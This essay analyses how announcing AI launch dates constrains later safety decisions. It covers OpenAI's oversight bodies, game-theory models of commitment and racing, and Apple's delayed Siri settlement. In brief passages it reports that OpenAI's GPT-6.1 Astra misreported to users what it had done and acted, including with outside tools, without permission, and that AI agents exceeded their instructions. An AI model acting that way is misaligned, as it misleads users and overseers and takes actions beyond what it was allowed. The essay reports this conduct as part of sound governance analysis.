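# How Public Product Announcements Constrain Later Safety Decisions Inside AI Companies

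## What an AI product announcement promises and who can still stop the launch

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies often announce products before they have finished testing them. Announcing early attracts customers and investors, and it gives people a reason to wait instead of buying from a competitor. But later tests sometimes reveal a danger after the company has already promised the product.

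Suppose a chief executive announces in October that a new health feature will reach users in December. In November, the company's testers find that a persistent user can get it to recommend dangerous doses of medicine. Their warning is a safety objection, a claim that releasing now carries a risk of harm that should delay or change the release. Someone now has to make the launch decision, choosing whether to release the feature in December anyway, release a cut-down version, wait, or drop it. The question is whether the company would release a feature in December that it would have held back if the chief executive had not announced it.

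### How much a company promises

An announcement is a public statement that a product or feature is coming. Some announcements leave a company much freer to change its plans than others.

- In a dated launch, the company names a day, month or season of release (the announced date). Anyone can check whether it kept its word, and other businesses may build plans of their own around the date.
- An undated preview commits the company to the product and leaves the timing open. On September 1, 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that it planned to release a model called Astra "soon", while also classing the model as critically capable at cyberattacks, as the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts. "Soon" turned out to mean the same month, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.
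- In a staged demonstration, an audience watches the product do something. The company has promised an ability more than a date, and it needs a version that works on stage, or seems to.
- An executive's post on social media is short and casual, and may lack the qualifications that a lawyer would add. It can still contain a date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attached a month to ChatGPT's "adult mode" in one.
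- Advertising for a product already on sale is probably the hardest to take back, because customers have paid. Apple advertised the iPhone 16 with a new version of its assistant Siri that it had not finished.

An internal target is a date that managers give their own staff. A company that misses one may lose sales to a rival, but it doesn't break a public promise.

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests. Zeff (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release on safety grounds. OpenAI appears to have kept the October target private, since the public seems to have learned of it from the news of the cancellation. The company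 confirmed the decision one day before its annual developer conference, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The case would be far more informative about the effect of announcements if Altman had presented the model there with a release date and OpenAI had found the problem a week later.

Internal targets can also rush testers, so a rushed test doesn't prove that a public announcement caused the rush. Staff described such internal pressure before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, according to a *Washington Post* story carried by the Sun Journal.

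### Who can block a release and who can only advise

OpenAI has published much of its procedure. Its core is a safety framework, a company's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do before release when a test shows danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, staff run automated tests on every major new model for dangerous ability in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. They write a report on the results. For a model that crosses the threshold OpenAI calls "High", they also describe how severe harm could happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well those work and how much risk remains.

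The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel inside the company. It can only recommend release, more testing or, if it judges the safeguards too weak, stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for a year at a time and can decide without them; the group has no power to "filibuster", in the framework's wording. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release. If the imaginary company with the health feature worked this way, the person who promised a December launch would also rule on the objection to that date.

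OpenAI's board can reverse that ruling. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the business's board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware News (2025) lists the same condition among the Delaware attorney general's terms. Read literally, this means the committee should not consider the sales OpenAI would lose by missing an announced date.

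The committee has used its power. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions and requests for data had held up other models as well. He said there had been no pushback. The coalition Not For Private Gain calls the testimony encouraging but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee stepped in. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time directors have any staff to help them oversee the business. It is unclear from the testimony whether OpenAI had announced a date for any of the delayed models, which matters because executives can more easily grant two extra weeks when the date is still private.

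Outside experts cannot block a launch. OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's abilities only where it thinks a release warrants it and "when available and feasible", and its advisory group "may opt" to seek independent opinions. The wording is just as loose in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document does firmly rule out deploying a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it defers to the older framework on who applies the rule, which leaves the decision to the chief executive.

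California law puts some outside pressure on developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of violating its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", then follow it and be honest about it. Companies publish a new model's safety report, called a system card, at launch, which is too late for it to stop the release.

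These rules also cover only a limited range of objections. In the 2026 framework, severe harm includes an incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. An adviser who fears that a chatbot feature will hurt lonely or very young users has a real concern, but neither document sets a threshold that would delay the launch because of it. The board committee could still halt the release, because its power to do so does not depend on the thresholds. Otherwise, the adviser has to persuade the people in charge of the product.

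How well safety staff can persuade others depends partly on their place in the company. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to trial coverage reposted by TechYes (2026). In July 2026 the company placed its safety teams under a single head of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give them an "earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions, while critics replied that a team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. Both could be right, because staff who join a project early can raise a problem before anyone sets a launch date, but may find it harder to press the issue afterwards if they report to the project's own leaders.

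A review can also fail because someone skips it. A former OpenAI employee testified at the same trial that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had deployed GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent.

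Less is public about Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. An independent trust can appoint four of its seven directors, and the founders control the shareholder vote for the other three. Yet in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, Stokel-Walker (2026) could not tell from the company's stock-market prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no "explicit mandate" to leave that decision to the board.

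### Safety and reliability

Reliability is how often a product does its job. A calendar assistant that books the wrong day is unreliable, while one that emails a user's medical appointments to an employer is unsafe. A company has an ordinary commercial reason to hold back an unreliable product, because customers will complain or leave. A delay for poor reliability is therefore weak evidence about whether safety staff can delay a launch once its date has been announced.

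OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model was not reliable enough to release safely. She said it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

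Each of these faults is both a safety risk and a product defect. A programmer has no use for an assistant that lies about having run the tests, even if the lie hurts no one. The case probably still counts as a matter of safety, since researchers raised the concerns and the model had done badly on tests of alignment, which measure how closely a model keeps to what people want from it. But because their objection at least partly matched OpenAI's commercial interest, the case is a weaker test of the researchers' influence than the headlines suggested.

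### The claim and its rivals

The strong form of the claim is that once a company has announced a release date, executives release the product on that date whatever the testers find. A single announced product delayed for safety reasons would refute this as a universal rule, so a defender could say only that it nearly always holds. The weak form is that an announcement makes safety objections less likely to succeed. Testers need stronger evidence to get the same result, or they get a warning label when they might otherwise have got a delay. Even many delays would not refute the weak form, because without the announcements there might have been more delays, or longer ones.

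Several things could produce the weaker effect. Breaking a promise loses a company money and damages its reputation. Executives who have committed themselves in public may interpret bad test results too favorably. A fixed date can leave testers too little time, and advisers who first hear of a product from its announcement can only object afterwards.

One rival explanation is that competition causes both the announcement and the hurry, and that the announcement itself has no effect. A chief executive who fears a competitor's launch will name an early date and shorten the tests, and would shorten them even without the announcement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition "drives progress" from a commercial perspective. More telling is the Preparedness Framework, which lets OpenAI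 lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, whether or not OpenAI has announced a product. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully raise the overall risk and must stay more protective than the other company.

Leaders' priorities could also explain both early announcements and brief testing. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very advanced AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leaders with those priorities would presumably do both even if announcing early had no effect on testing.

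The other rival explanation is selection. Companies may mostly announce products they already believe to be safe and keep quiet about the doubtful ones. Announced products would then launch on time because few of them had serious problems. An outsider who saw only those launches could easily conclude that the announcements had kept companies from delaying.

### What evidence could separate them

The clearest comparison would be between similar products from the same company, under the same competitive pressure, some with an announced date and some without. If the products with announced dates were released after less testing, or with more objections unresolved, neither competition nor the leaders' priorities could easily explain the difference. If anything, how companies choose which products get announced dates would work against such a difference. GPT-6.1 Astra could be one half of such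 a pair, since it had no announced date and an objection to it prevailed. But it is an imperfect example, because OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it already had a new product to sell.

A second comparison is between objections raised before and after an announcement. If staff win a certain kind of objection before it and lose the same kind after it, the announcement is a likely cause. OpenAI's adult mode is relevant because advisers objected when the promise was already public. But late objections are not a fair sample. Staff may have settled the easy problems early, and any fix is harder with less time left, whether or not the product has been announced. Announcement dates set for reasons unrelated to the product would make the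 comparison fairer. A company that schedules its yearly conference long in advance will sometimes announce a product early in testing and sometimes late, more or less by accident.

Either comparison needs a record of who objected, when, and what happened next. Companies keep most of that record private, and some of it may never exist because employees can keep their objections to themselves. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. A company where announcements silence employees could therefore look, from outside, like one where nobody had any objections.

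## How an announcement changes the calculation for delaying a launch

A company can always miss a date it has announced. Whether the date affects its later decisions depends on what the company would lose by missing it, which could be nothing or a large part of the product's value.

### Promises that are costly to break

People sometimes gain by limiting their own choices. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the example of union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect the employer to offer $1.60. Before the talks, the officials persuade their members that any competent negotiator could get close to $2. Now they can't accept $1.60, because the members would revolt or replace them. An employer who understands this has a reason to offer more.

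Commitment, in Schelling's sense, means giving oneself more to lose by backing out of a promise, so that others believe it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he traced his book *The Strategy of Conflict* to the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) credits this emphasis on commitment with helping to shape modern game theory.

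A launch date can work in the same way. Customers are more likely to wait for a product, and competitors are more likely to give up on a similar one, if the company would plainly suffer for failing to deliver. The chief executive announces the date to influence customers and competitors, but the announcement also leaves the executive less room to give way when the company's safety testers later argue for a delay.

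Schelling thought commitments backed by reputation were hard to establish and fairly easy to weaken. They work only when people can see both the promise and its outcome, and they lose force when people can't tell whether the outcome breaks the promise. Anyone who backs down needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of the original promise that the other side finds persuasive. A company that delays a product because its testers found a danger has a better excuse than one that is merely late, so its reputation may suffer less. But to use that excuse, it has to tell people about the danger.

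*Commitment Tactics* (2009), a chapter on bargaining theory, deals with commitments that people can revoke, but only at some loss to themselves. Most launch announcements are probably of this kind. Cheap talk, by contrast, is a statement that people can make and go back on without losing anything.

Vaporware is the software industry's word for a product that a company announces long before it can deliver it, if it ever does. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao reported in 2001 that 47% of 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 arrived more than three months late.

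A company can have good reasons to announce a product early even when it may not deliver. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, consider products that become more useful as more people use them. Each person who waits for the new version instead of buying the established one makes the established one less attractive to the next buyer. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* describes how an established company may falsely announce a product to discourage a rival from developing the same thing.

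*Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) shows that even a non-binding announcement can partly reveal a product's quality when the company has a reputation to protect. However, *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) found that the stock market reacted positively to announcements containing evidence that made them hard to reverse, but not to those a company could easily take back. If a company makes an announcement it can easily drop, it stays free to delay the launch, but investors might not believe the announcement.

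### The delay threshold

A simple model, with invented numbers, can illustrate how much the cost of backing down matters. It treats the company as a single decision-maker that cares only about money, and it uses five quantities:

- p is the probability of serious harm if the company releases now.
- H is the company's own loss if that harm occurs.
- r is the share of the risk that a delay would remove.
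- D is the ordinary cost of delay, such as lost sales.
- A is the cost of breaking the announcement, over and above D.

On average, delaying saves the company p × r × H and costs it D + A. Delay is therefore worthwhile when p is greater than the delay threshold, (D + A) / (rH).

Suppose a launch could cause harm that would cost the company $2 billion, and a delay would halve the probability of that harm but lose $20 million in sales. Without an announcement, the delay is worth its expected cost if the probability of harm is above 2%, which is $20 million divided by $1 billion (half of the $2 billion). If the chief executive has announced the launch date and missing it would cost another $80 million, the threshold rises to 10%.

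If the testers put the probability of harm at 1%, a delay saves $10 million on average. That is less than the lost sales, so the company launches whether or not it has announced anything. At 15%, a delay saves $150 million, and the company waits in either case. The announcement changes the decision only when the probability is between 2% and 10%. At 5%, for instance, a delay saves $50 million, which is more than the $20 million it would cost without an announcement but less than the $100 million it would cost after one.

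How often this happens depends on how many objections fall within that range. If testers mostly found trivial or glaring faults, announcements would change few launch decisions. But faults between those extremes are probably common, because serious harms from AI products are often unlikely and hard to estimate. This is a guess, and it may not hold for a particular company.

A company can also release part of a product. Suppose it could keep the date by removing the riskiest function, which would cost $30 million and remove 40% of the risk. At a 5% probability of harm, the restriction saves $40 million on average, for a net gain of $10 million. Without an announcement, the company would rather delay, for a net gain of $30 million. After the announcement, a delay would bring a net loss of $50 million, so the company releases the restricted version on time. The testers get some of the protection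 they wanted, but less than they would have got without the announcement.

A company faces the consequences of breaking its announcement only if it misses the announced date. A fault that testers find in October may be easy to fix before a December launch, but the same fault may not be if they find it in late November.

The announcement raises the threshold for a delay by A / (rH), so it blocks a wider range of objections when a delay would do little good. If two more weeks of testing would remove only a tenth of the risk, the same $80 million raises the threshold from 10% to 50%.

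*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company that either launches at once or spends a first period testing. The average saving from the test has the same form as p × r × H. It is the probability that the product is unsafe, times the chance that the test catches it, times the company's liability. If the company values profits in both periods equally, testing first is never more profitable than launching at once when the test catches fewer than half of unsafe products. The company does better to launch, learn for certain whether the product is safe, and withdraw it if it isn't. This reasoning assumes that withdrawal stops the harm, and it means that the product's safety is tested on its first users.

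A company is made up of people with their own interests. Schelling's union officials feared for their own positions, and a chief executive who has promised a product on stage may fear personal embarrassment, which doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Where the chief executive also makes the launch decision, as at OpenAI, that fear may in effect add to the company's own loss as a reason not to back down.

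### When other people bear the harm

H counts only what the company would lose. Suppose the harm still comes to $2 billion, but users and the public bear most of it and the company pays $200 million, so a delay saves the company a tenth as much as before. Its threshold for delaying is then 20% without the announcement and 100% with it. After the announcement, it would only break even by delaying a product certain to do serious harm, while someone who counted the full $2 billion would still delay if the probability of serious harm were above 10%.

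California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation would hardly change these sums. OpenAI's board committee, which must set aside stockholders' interests on safety, should presumably count the full $2 billion and leave out D and A.

Delaying a good product also deprives outsiders of its benefits. Choi and colleagues find that a company without rivals is too eager to launch only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to its liability exceeds the ratio of customers' benefit to its profit. If customers gain twice what the company earns, the total harm must be more than three times the company's liability for it to be too eager. In the example above, the total harm is ten times the company's loss, so the company would be too eager to launch even before announcing anything.

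### When the announcement is vague

A company that has promised a model "soon" can wait a few weeks without clearly breaking its word. If the vague wording lowers the cost of breaking the announcement from $80 million to $10 million, the threshold in the original example falls from 10% to 3%. Canceling the product could still be expensive.

A vague announcement might even make delay easier. It gives customers a reason to wait, so the company may lose fewer of them by postponing than if it had said nothing. Suppose the announcement halves the ordinary cost of delay to $10 million, and breaking it costs only another $5 million. The threshold is then 1.5%, lower than the 2% with no announcement. Even the weak form of the claim would be false for announcements like this.

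The company can also keep quiet until it has decided. *Real Option AI* (2025) models AI product releases and finds that a company facing a close decision about an upgrade sometimes does best to temporarily stop publishing signals about performance and safety. If companies treat launch dates the same way, they will mostly announce products whose release was never in much doubt, as in the selection explanation.

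### What rivals add

Competitors can raise the cost of delay. If a rival is about to launch, waiting might cost a company $100 million in sales instead of $20 million, and the company would then accept a risk of up to 10% even if it had announced nothing. An outsider who saw it accept a 5% risk could not tell whether the announcement or the rival was the reason.

Rivals' announcements can also conflict. Schelling imagines two bargainers who each commit themselves by letter before the other's letter arrives, and get stuck in incompatible positions. If two AI companies each announce a launch date to deter the other, both could end up bound by a burdensome promise and still facing a competitor.

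In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models the race in more detail. Two companies begin work at the same time. The quality of their systems rises quickly at first and then more slowly, and the higher the quality at release, the less the release harms society. The first company to release gets more than half the market, and profits are worth less the later they come. The companies' profits do not depend on the harm to society.

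A company with no rival would keep improving its product until further improvement no longer made up for the delayed profits. If two rivals plan to release on the same day, each can take a larger share by releasing slightly earlier, which gives the other a reason to release earlier still. They stop moving their dates up once the product would be so poor that releasing it first is worth no more than releasing a better one second.

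In Qi's example, quality after time t is q(t) = 1 − exp(−t), harm is (1 − q)², and the discount rate is 0.1. A company with no rival would release at t = 2.40, when quality is 0.91 and harm is 0.008. If the first mover gets about 56% of the market, companies stop undercutting each other at t = 1, when quality is 0.63 and harm is 0.135, because 56% of the market for the poorer product is then worth as much, after discounting, as 44% of the market for the better one at t = 2.40. If the first mover gets 70%, the release comes at t = 0.38.

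In Qi's analysis, both companies release at that early moment. But under the model's payoffs, each would get less from a tie than it could by releasing after the other, so one should lead and the other should wait. This weakens one piece of Qi's evidence, the release of four leading AI models within two weeks in November 2025, because under those payoffs some of the companies should have waited.

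In Qi's model, companies rush even though they have promised customers nothing. The pressure to rush may also lead a company to break a public promise to be careful. Qi recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued.

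Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two companies advance a technology knowing they risk a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk outweighs the gain from getting further ahead. If news of a stop travels too slowly, they may keep going until disaster comes, and if they trust each other too little, they always do. The result differs from Qi's partly because Qi's companies lose nothing in a disaster. Publicity could help here, because rivals can respond to a delay they know about. But Fudenberg and Koh model a permanent stop, and a delay of a few weeks gives a rival much less reason to follow.

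Rivals can also make companies too slow to launch. In the duopoly that Choi and colleagues study, companies with similar technology may each delay launching so that the other discovers the faults first. Under other conditions, each rushes only because it expects the other to rush. In that situation, a rival's announcement could plausibly start a race by making the rival's early launch look certain.

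### Whether safety work stops at the announcement

Some regulators make companies wait between declaring a product finished and releasing it. Qi calls this declaration an announcement, though it is a formal step rather than a promise to customers. According to Qi, a mandatory wait makes products worse because work stops at the declaration. Reviewers need a fixed version to examine, as they do with a new drug. With a wait of 0.25, companies that still want to release products at t = 1 must declare them finished at t = 0.75, when quality is lower, and harm rises from 0.135 to 0.223.

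The proof has a gap. The wait delays the leader's and the follower's profits by the same amount, which reduces both by the same proportion, so they are still equal at t = 1. With these payoffs, the companies would finish work at t = 1 and release at t = 1.25, and harm would stay at 0.135. Harm would reach 0.223 only if something kept the release date at t = 1.

A promise to customers could do that. If a company has said in public that its product will arrive at t = 1, and a regulator then requires a frozen version for review, the company has to finish sooner or break its word. The harm under a wait of 0.25 therefore depends both on whether work continues and on whether the date can move:

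| | Release stays at t = 1 | Release moves to t = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Work stops when the wait begins | 0.223 | 0.135 |
| Work continues during the wait | 0.135 | 0.082 |

Qi accepts that a waiting period before release would reduce harm if companies could keep working on their products during it and released them later. But companies in a race might cancel the benefit by declaring their products finished early and working on them until the original release date. Qi therefore prefers minimum quality standards, which a company can't meet by declaring its product finished early.

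Work on a product usually continues after an ordinary announcement, as it did on Apple's Siri. A freeze on that work is more plausible during a formal review. Qi gives the example of China, where generative AI services have had to pass a security assessment before release since August 2023, but treats the effect on their quality as an open question.

In Qi's model, harm falls automatically as development continues, but a real company could spend the extra weeks making its product faster rather than safer. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that centers on this trade-off, in which a company cannot spend the same resources on both speed and safety.

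Delaying a launch can reduce harm even if the product doesn't change in the meantime, provided testers find a fault and the company then drops the product. Qi's main model excludes this possibility because quality rises on a known path and testing never reveals a problem. An extension adds uncertainty but assumes that a company can't withdraw after its declaration, so the company can't drop the product in response to a safety objection.

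Other people can also use the delay to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that can find security flaws in software. Attackers only have to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it, while defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and wait for users to install it. If everyone gets the system on the same day, the attackers therefore tend to finish first. Giving defenders early access offsets this disadvantage, even if the system itself never changes.

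Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview. Its Project Glasswing gave selected partners early access, and Mozilla reportedly used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for this model is 24 weeks, which would make attacks about a fifth less frequent than they would be with an immediate public release. The exact figures deserve little weight because the estimates of what each model can do come from a panel of AI-simulated experts. The benefit also depends on who has access, because keeping the model from everyone gives defenders no head start.

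In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, attackers also respond by attacking sooner when they expect a repair, which can make extra spending on defense cost more than the harm it prevents. This kind of head start would also do little for users of a health chatbot, who have no software to repair before the chatbot starts giving them advice.

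## What it costs to break an announced promise: Apple's Siri and the market evidence

Apple's case gives a real figure for the cost of backing down, unlike the invented $80 million in the earlier example. Apple promised a new version of Siri, the voice assistant on its phones, and released it more than a year late. Buyers sued, and Apple agreed to pay $250 million.

### From the keynote to the release

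On June 10, 2024, at its annual developer conference, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a group of AI features. The most ambitious was a more personal Siri, which would draw on a user's emails, messages and files, recognize what was on the screen and take actions inside apps. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* describes one example, in which Siri answered "when does my mom's flight land?" by combining information from several apps.

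Apple did not show journalists the new Siri working. John Gruber, who has written about Apple for two decades, attended the press briefings after the keynote. In Daring Fireball's *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino*, he recalls watching Apple's staff demonstrate other Apple Intelligence features live. By March 2025, Apple had shipped only features it could already demonstrate in June 2024. An outsider could therefore have guessed quite early that the Siri promise was risky, and Gruber was angry with himself for missing it.

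Apple promoted the new Siri at the iPhone 16 launch in September 2024 and in a commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey. At the time, the technology was a "barely working prototype", according to a Bloomberg report cited in Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*.

On March 7, 2025, Apple admitted that the promised Siri features were taking longer than it had thought and said it now expected to release them "in the coming year". Gruber had expected them by June 2025. According to Axios, Bloomberg obtained details of a staff meeting at which executives called the delay "ugly" and "embarrassing". Robby Walker, who ran the Siri team, told staff that Apple had delayed the features because of quality issues. *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, in a passage quoted by Willison, says they worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the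 time. Walker added that competitors might have launched them "in this state or worse".

Apple took the commercial off YouTube. In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for the US advertising industry, recommended that Apple change or drop some of its claims, as BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) records. The problem was an "Available Now" banner above descriptions of features that Apple rolled out over six months, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026).

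Apple told the National Advertising Division that it had permanently withdrawn its video of the more personal Siri, so the division did not rule on whether the video was misleading (National Advertising Division, 2025). The division treats the video's claims as if it had recommended withdrawing them and Apple had agreed.

Apple released the new assistant, by then called Siri AI, with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026 (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). That was 18 months after Apple admitted the delay and two years after it launched the iPhone 16.

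Apple made its second announcement more carefully. When it presented Siri AI in June 2026, it let developers start testing the assistant the same day but told the public only that it would arrive "this fall". According to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), Siri AI would start as a beta, in English only, and would not initially reach iPhones in the European Union or users in China. Apple named the exact day only at its fall iPhone event. The earlier embarrassment may explain this caution, or Apple may simply have had a better product to show.

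### The price of the consumer lawsuit

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in federal court in California on March 19, 2025, twelve days after the company admitted the delay. The filing date comes from the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026); some reports, including The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m*, wrongly give the year as 2024. The court later combined seven similar cases with Landsheft's.

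Apple signed the settlement in May 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It has to pay $250 million in total, including the fees of the buyers' lawyers and the cost of running the scheme. US residents can claim if they bought any iPhone 16 model, an iPhone 15 Pro or a 15 Pro Max between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025. About 36 million devices qualify according to The Next Web, while *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly 37 million.

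The payment starts at $25 a device, but it can rise to $95 if few people claim or fall below $25 if many do. The newsletter TidBITS calculated that the payment would reach $95 if buyers claimed for about 1.8 million devices, roughly one in twenty.

Judge Noël Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She had not given final approval by early December, and Lake reports that the court will hold the final approval hearing on February 24, 2027. The agreement requires Apple to pay only about $5.4 million before then.

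Apple reported net income of about $112 billion for its 2025 financial year. The settlement is about 0.2% of that, or less than one day's profit.

Experts working for the buyers' lawyers estimated that customers had overpaid by $61.06 a device, or almost $2.3 billion across 37 million devices. That is about nine times the settlement, though Apple would still have earned it back in little more than a week. The lawyers had reasons to accept less. They listed the timing of the features' eventual release among the uncertainties of going to trial, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* (2026). A buyer who gets a feature late has presumably lost less than one who never gets it.

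$250 million would matter much more to most companies than to Apple. In the earlier example, a delay was worthwhile if the probability of harm was above 2%. An extra cost of $250 million would raise that threshold to 27%.

But few companies have paid this much for a late feature. In Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *$250 Million Settlement Proposed in Apple AI False Advertising Case*, Brian Danitz, one of the buyers' lawyers, calls the settlement one of the largest in a false advertising case. Loeb & Loeb report that both sides noted there had been few consumer class actions about exaggerated AI claims. Most such disputes have gone to regulators or to the advertising industry's own watchdog. One unusually large settlement can't show what companies normally pay for breaking a promise.

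### Why the sales mattered more than the keynote

The 2024 keynote cost Apple money only through the purchases that followed it. Someone who watched it and bought nothing gets no money from the settlement. The buyers argued that Apple's promotion of the new Siri had led them to pay more for a phone than they otherwise would have. The keynote still mattered, because the claim period starts on that day and covers the iPhone 15 Pro, which Apple had launched the year before.

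A dispute among the buyers shows how closely their claims were tied to the promised Siri features. Five buyers opposed the settlement because they thought some claims were worth far more than others. Judge Wise disagreed, reasoning that the features had the same underlying value on every eligible phone.

Apple's potential liability therefore grew with each phone it sold. If it had admitted the delay just before the iPhone 16 went on sale, the claimants would mostly have been people who had bought an iPhone 15 Pro that summer. A company that finds a danger in an advertised feature has the same financial reason to tell customers quickly, even if it doesn't yet know how long a fix will take.

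Most chatbot companies would owe much less, because they sell many of their subscriptions by the month and give some services away. A subscriber who joined because of an announced feature can cancel after a month or two. An executive who promises a chatbot feature on social media probably creates little legal liability, unless the company has also sold long contracts based on that promise.

A good reason for the delay might not protect the company either. The buyers accused Apple of fraud, which generally requires showing that the seller knew its statements were false or did not care. They also claimed breach of warranty, which generally doesn't depend on what the seller knew. A company that advertised a feature in good faith and then found it dangerous could therefore still owe its customers money for withholding it. Those customers have overpaid by the same amount as if the company were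 merely late, though they may think better of it.

### The legal risk of releasing something harmful

Buyers might well have sued Apple even if it had released the new Siri on time, claiming that they had overpaid for an assistant that failed up to a third of the time. Part of the $250 million is therefore not really a cost of the delay. The Clarkson Law Firm, which represents Landsheft, has also sued Google and OpenAI over AI they did release, as Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* notes.

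Injury claims are different. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had rushed the model behind it to market. Such a family has lost far more than $61, but it has to persuade a court that the product caused a particular death.

Buyers of a missing feature have an easier case to prove. They need to show that the company advertised the feature, that it did not arrive and what it was worth. Apple still asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the buyers had not shown that they relied on its statements. But the buyers' losses are similar enough for one court to handle millions of claims together.

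The legal cost of withholding a promised feature is fairly predictable, while the cost of releasing it is uncertain. A certain cost of $250 million is equal, on average, to a 10% chance of a $2.5 billion one. If the company's lawyers expect injury claims to cost less than $250 million on average, legal costs alone favor release. This applies mainly to companies that have already sold a great deal by promising the feature. A company that has sold nothing that way would pay almost nothing for withholding the feature, so even a small chance of an injury claim favors delay.

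### What shareholders lose

South Korea's National Pension Service leads a second lawsuit, brought by Apple investors. It alleges that Apple barely had a working prototype in June 2024 and presented the new Siri with video mock-ups of technology that did not exist. The allegations appear in *Apple, Inc.*, a page by Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, a law firm that represents investors. The original complaint covered shareholders who may have lost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac.

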